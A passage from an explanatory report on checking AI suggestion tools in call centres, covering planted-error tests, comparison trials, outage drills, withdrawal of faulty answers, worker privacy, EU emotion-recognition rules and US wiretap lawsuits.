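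That margin assumes that each planted error is an independent test. If ten agents each saw ten errors, the margin is too narrow, because results from the same agent tend to be similar, depending on how careful the agent is. If the correlation between those results is 0.1, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the margin grows to about 13 points. Testing many agents with a few errors each is therefore better.

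A test with 100 planted errors can reveal poor filtering, but it is too small to reliably detect a modest improvement. If a new card design cut the share of errors that get through from 40% to 30%, the margin of error on the difference between two such tests would be about 13 points, so the drop could easily be chance. The employer would need about 350 planted errors in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size.

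The practice calls also need many correct suggestions. If every suggestion is wrong, an agent can get a perfect score by ignoring them all. With 400 correct suggestions and the 100 wrong ones, the same test measures the correct-use rate to within about 4 percentage points.

The planted errors should resemble those the tool really makes. An outdated refund window tests whether agents know the current policy, while an invented fee tests whether they notice that the source is missing. To test for omission errors, the organisers can remove an alert that should have appeared, or have a checker stay silent while the agent follows a wrong rule. They could also include a suggestion that is accurate but steers the customer away from a refund she is entitled to.

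Agents probably perform better on practice calls than on real ones. People check more carefully when they know they are being tested, and a fifth of the cards in this test are wrong, which is likely to make agents warier than if one in fifty were. The organisers can make the test more realistic by keeping the usual time targets and, in chat, by having agents serve a second customer at the same time. They can also mix practice calls into the normal queue, as long as agents know that some calls are practice.

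Employers shouldn't plant errors in real conversations. Airport security uses a similar test, in which X-ray software adds a fake weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. But the screener learns that the weapon was fake straight after deciding, and the passenger is never at risk. In a conversation, the listener hears the false answer before anyone can stop it. A patient may act on it before the clinic reaches her, and the clinic will have deliberately made its own staff mislead her. The false answer may also end up in her file.

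Practice chats can provide similar evidence to planting errors in live chats, without the risk to customers. A live chat system could in principle block a planted error after the agent presses send, but if the block failed even once, a customer would receive a falsehood that the employer had written on purpose.

### Comparison groups and planned outages

Planted errors measure how well speakers filter out the AI's mistakes, but not whether listeners are better off with the tool. To measure that, the employer needs to compare speakers who have the tool with a randomly chosen group who don't.

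Alibaba's trial is a good model for testing an AI assistant. Agents without the assistant kept their panel of customer information and a searchable library of standard replies, so Ni and colleagues measured what the assistant added to ordinary tools. The same algorithm assigned customers to agents throughout, and agents worked independently, so the groups were unlikely to affect each other. In an office where colleagues share tips, randomising whole teams may be better.

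An employer that copies this design should add the share of conversations containing a wrong answer as a main outcome. If that share were 10% without the tool and 7% with it, experts would need to review about 1,350 conversations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Reviewing them would be a lot of work, but a large call centre handles that many conversations in a morning. Reviewers could concentrate on topics with clear rules.

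The software can also run for the comparison group with its suggestions hidden. The employer can then see which suggestions would have been wrong and how agents answered the same kinds of questions on their own. The Copenhagen trial hid emergency alerts in this way. Hiding them was easy to justify while nobody knew whether they helped, but it would be hard to defend hiding an alert known to save lives.

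It makes sense to keep a small comparison group without the tool after the launch, because vendors change their models and employers change their rules. The agents in the group should rotate, and their bonuses shouldn't depend on keeping up with colleagues who have the tool.

An outage drill tests how speakers cope when the tool disappears. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to rely on accidental crashes, but an employer could switch the tool off for an hour for a random tenth of its agents and check whether their answers are right. Supervisors should be available to help, and the hour shouldn't count towards anyone's targets. Emergency dispatchers should do the drill with simulated calls.

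A drill also reveals practical problems, such as agents who no longer know where to find the refund policy. It is a poor test of long-term skill loss, because people can concentrate harder for an hour than they would for a month. To find out whether the tool caused any poor results, the employer would have to compare these agents with equally experienced ones who never had the tool.

### Who should watch what

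No single party can see every fault. The vendor can compare results across many employers but doesn't know that a particular shop has shortened its refund period. The agent may know about the change but sees only his own calls.

| Who | What to watch | What to do about a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Transcription errors by accent, invented facts, results before and after a model change | Fix it and warn every employer with the same version |
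| Employer | Outdated documents, pass-through and correct-use rates, complaints | Correct the documents, change the targets or switch off a type of suggestion |
| Supervisor | Whether speakers have time to check, and reports that resemble each other | Withdraw a bad suggestion and warn the team |
| Speaker | Suggestions that conflict with what they know | Reject the suggestion and report it with one click |

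The employer has the biggest share of the duties because it controls the documents, the targets and the training. It should also run its own tests of the vendor's product, since the vendor has an interest in good results. The speaker's duty is deliberately small because an agent with three seconds to answer can't also write a report. The screen should let the agent flag a card and explain later.

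### Stopping an error that repeats

One wrong card can mislead many customers, so the employer needs to notice when agents keep rejecting the same one. In the example with 1,000 suggestions, agents rejected 26%. At that rate, if 20 agents see the refund card in a day, about five would reject it. Twelve or more rejections would happen by chance about 1 time in 700, which is rare enough to justify an alert. But an employer that monitors 700 cards this way should expect roughly one false alarm a day, so someone has to read the card before deciding that it is wrong.

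This alert fails when agents believe the error, because the rejection rate then stays normal. A better safeguard is to look for outdated information whenever a policy changes. On the day the window drops to 30 days, someone should search every article, stored answer and recent card for "45 days". In the refund call, this search would have found the old article two months before the customer rang.

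Once somebody finds a bad card, a supervisor should be able to withdraw it within minutes, without waiting for the vendor. Withdrawing it has to block stored copies as well as new ones. The agent's screen should then show a note that the answer is under review, because he might take an empty space to mean that nothing is wrong. Withdrawing a good card by mistake does little harm, since agents can look the answer up for a few hours. The shop should use the log to find and contact customers who have already heard the wrong answer.

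Carter recommends treating changes to the knowledge base like software releases, with approvals, effective dates and a way to roll them back. Rolling back helps if the latest change caused the fault. It wouldn't have helped in the refund call, because nobody had updated the article and an older version would also have said 45 days. The new policy's effective date would have been more useful, because the software could have stopped showing the old article that day.

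These measures won't work if speakers are afraid to reject suggestions. Cisco's report includes the assistant's adoption rate, which an employer could easily make a target. Agents would then have a reason to read out suggestions they doubted, and the rejection rate would stop being a warning sign. Employers should promise not to penalise anyone for rejecting a suggestion in good faith, even if the suggestion turns out to have been right, and should exclude time spent checking suggestions from handling-time targets. Agents who report that they passed on an error need the same protection, or the employer may not hear about it until a customer complains.

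### Which practices have evidence behind them

Researchers have tried some of these practices in workplaces or experiments, while others are only sensible recommendations.

| Practice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Random comparison group | Tested at Alibaba and in the Kenyan clinics |
| Running the tool with its output hidden | Tested in Copenhagen and in the Spanish consultations |
| Expert review of suggestions and responses | Tested in Nigeria and Kenya, where experts often disagreed |
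| Planted errors | Tested in experiments with physicians, but not as a routine workplace check |
| Comparing speakers' rates with their peers' | Unresolved red alerts fell at Penda, which made other changes at the same time |
| Planned outages | Recommended, based on what researchers learned from accidental ones |
| A full log with replay | Recommended, and partly available in products |
| Alerts for repeated faults, and quick withdrawal | Recommended |
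| Protection for speakers who reject suggestions | Recommended |

The tested practices are mostly ways to measure errors. There is much less evidence on whether measuring errors reduces them, and the best example is Penda's feedback to clinicians. The recommendations near the bottom of the table are still worth following because they are a small burden compared with the harm they could prevent, though replay and full logs intrude more on privacy than the others.

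### Watching the tool means watching people

A log with enough information to explain one wrong answer also records in detail how an agent works. Cisco's session records include the agent's name and team, and managers can filter by agent. A manager looking for a bad article could end up ranking staff by how often they reject cards.

Anyone looking for faulty suggestions rarely needs to know who received them. The employer can replace names with codes and allow them to be matched to names only for specific reasons, such as a complaint or suspected misconduct. This makes it harder to notice that one agent needs training. Agents should be able to see their own entries because they may need them to defend themselves.

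Callers lose privacy too, because they may mention an illness or read out a card number, and they didn't choose the tool. Keeping only the suggestion and the few sentences around it would protect them better than keeping whole calls. Deleting everything quickly would protect them best, but the shop might then have no logs to check when someone complains. In the refund call, the complaint came 12 days later, so logs deleted after a week would already have been gone.

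### Emotion recognition in EU workplaces

Some call-centre software also estimates how people feel. In the EU, most uses of this on staff have been illegal since February 2025. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban covers AI that infers emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as voice or facial expression, except for medical or safety purposes. The Commission's reasons are that the technology is unreliable and that workers are in a weak position to object.

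Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices* (2025) cites one of the Commission's examples, a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track employees' emotions. A tool that judged from an agent's voice that he was annoyed and reported this to his manager would clearly be illegal. The Commission's guidelines allow such tools for personal training if the results are not shared with the people responsible for HR, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

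CMS's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Part II* explains that the ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text, or a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions by voice. Tracking customers this way counts as high-risk instead. The EU would therefore have allowed the power-grid centre's warnings about a customer's tone, but not the same warnings about an agent's. Calling the result an "attitude" wouldn't avoid the ban, because the Commission treats an angry attitude as an emotion.

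A phone call contains both voices, so a system meant to analyse customers can easily analyse the agent too. The Commission says employers must make sure the system doesn't track employees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that it is unclear whether the ban applies to a tool that can infer emotions but is mainly used for something else, such as transcription. The safest choice for an employer is to switch off emotion inference for the agent's side of the call.

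An employer that monitors customers' emotions may break data protection law even if the AI Act doesn't ban the monitoring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Hungary's data protection authority found in 2022 that Budapest Bank had broken the rules by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in its calls.

### US lawsuits over AI that listens to calls

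In the US, callers have sued vendors and employers under wiretap laws, most often in California. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 requires everyone on a call to consent to interception or to the recording of a confidential conversation. Damages start at $5,000 per violation, and callers don't have to prove harm, according to Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690, Narrowing Private Rights of Action Under CIPA* (2026). If each call counted as one violation, damages for 1,000 calls would be at least $5 million.

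These cases depend on whether the vendor counts as a tool or an eavesdropper. The shop is a party to its own calls, so it can't eavesdrop on them. A vendor that uses the calls only to serve the shop can argue that it is an extension of the shop, like a tape recorder. A vendor that uses the calls for its own purposes, such as training its model, looks more like an outsider listening in. Courts disagree about vendors that could use the calls for their own purposes but may not have done so.

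The best-known case, *Ambriz v. Google, LLC*, concerns software that can prompt human agents. Misael Ambriz had called Verizon's customer service, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California first dismissed the case but let Ambriz amend the complaint, and in February 2025 it allowed the new version to proceed. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that Google's ability to use the calls may be enough at this stage, whether or not it used them.

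The case is still at an early stage. In August 2026, the plaintiffs argued that Google couldn't rely on consent drawn from its business customers' policies (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026). In September, Google was again asking the court to dismiss the case (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case*, 2026).

Later rulings have differed. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a November 2025 decision that let a case against the call-analysis company Invoca go ahead. That court also accepted the capability test, but the callers had alleged that Invoca actually used the data too. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim against RingCentral, whose software transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. The caller had sued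 only under the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. According to *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (Cahoy, 2026), the court considered the AI analysis central to the service, and improving the AI with call data at least incidental to it.

The capability test may also matter less once a case reaches the evidence. In a 2025 case about chat on Converse's website, a federal appeals court found no proof that the vendor had read any messages, even if it could have (Fisher Phillips, *Federal Appeals Court Hands Out Win in Website Chat Wiretap Case*). The courts that ruled against Google and Invoca decided only whether the callers' allegations, if true, would be enough for a claim, not whether the companies had broken the law.

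Employers sometimes win on technical grounds. In June 2026, a court rejected a claim against Papa John's and its call-centre contractor under a section of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) that covers calls between landline, mobile and cordless phones, because the contractor's agents took calls on computers, which the court did not count as landlines. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for companies that face such suits, still advises them to treat this argument as a backup and to tell callers clearly that calls are recorded. California narrowed the law in September 2026, but only for certain claims about tracking on websites and apps. Fenwick notes that callers can still sue over wiretapping and recording.

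The usual announcement that "this call may be recorded" might not be enough if another company's AI is analysing the call live. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a case about an AI that answered a restaurant's phone, the caller argues that such a notice didn't mention the AI company or its use of her call. She also quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence that it uses conversations to improve its services, according to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026).

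A vendor needs examples of errors to fix its tool, but using calls to improve the tool weakens the vendor's claim to be just an extension of the employer. The employer can reduce this risk by keeping the full log itself and sending the vendor only the faulty card and its source, without the caller's words. It should also tell callers before the conversation starts that an outside company's AI will listen and help the agent. A contract that forbids the vendor to use the calls is useful, but under the capability test it may not be enough if the vendor is still technically able to use them.

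The employer also needs a reliable record of the caller's consent. Farley and Saladrigas describe lawsuits by patients who say that AI recorded their medical visits without permission and that the notes it generated falsely stated they had agreed. A log should keep the notice the caller actually heard and the answer they gave, because the tool's summary can be wrong about consent.
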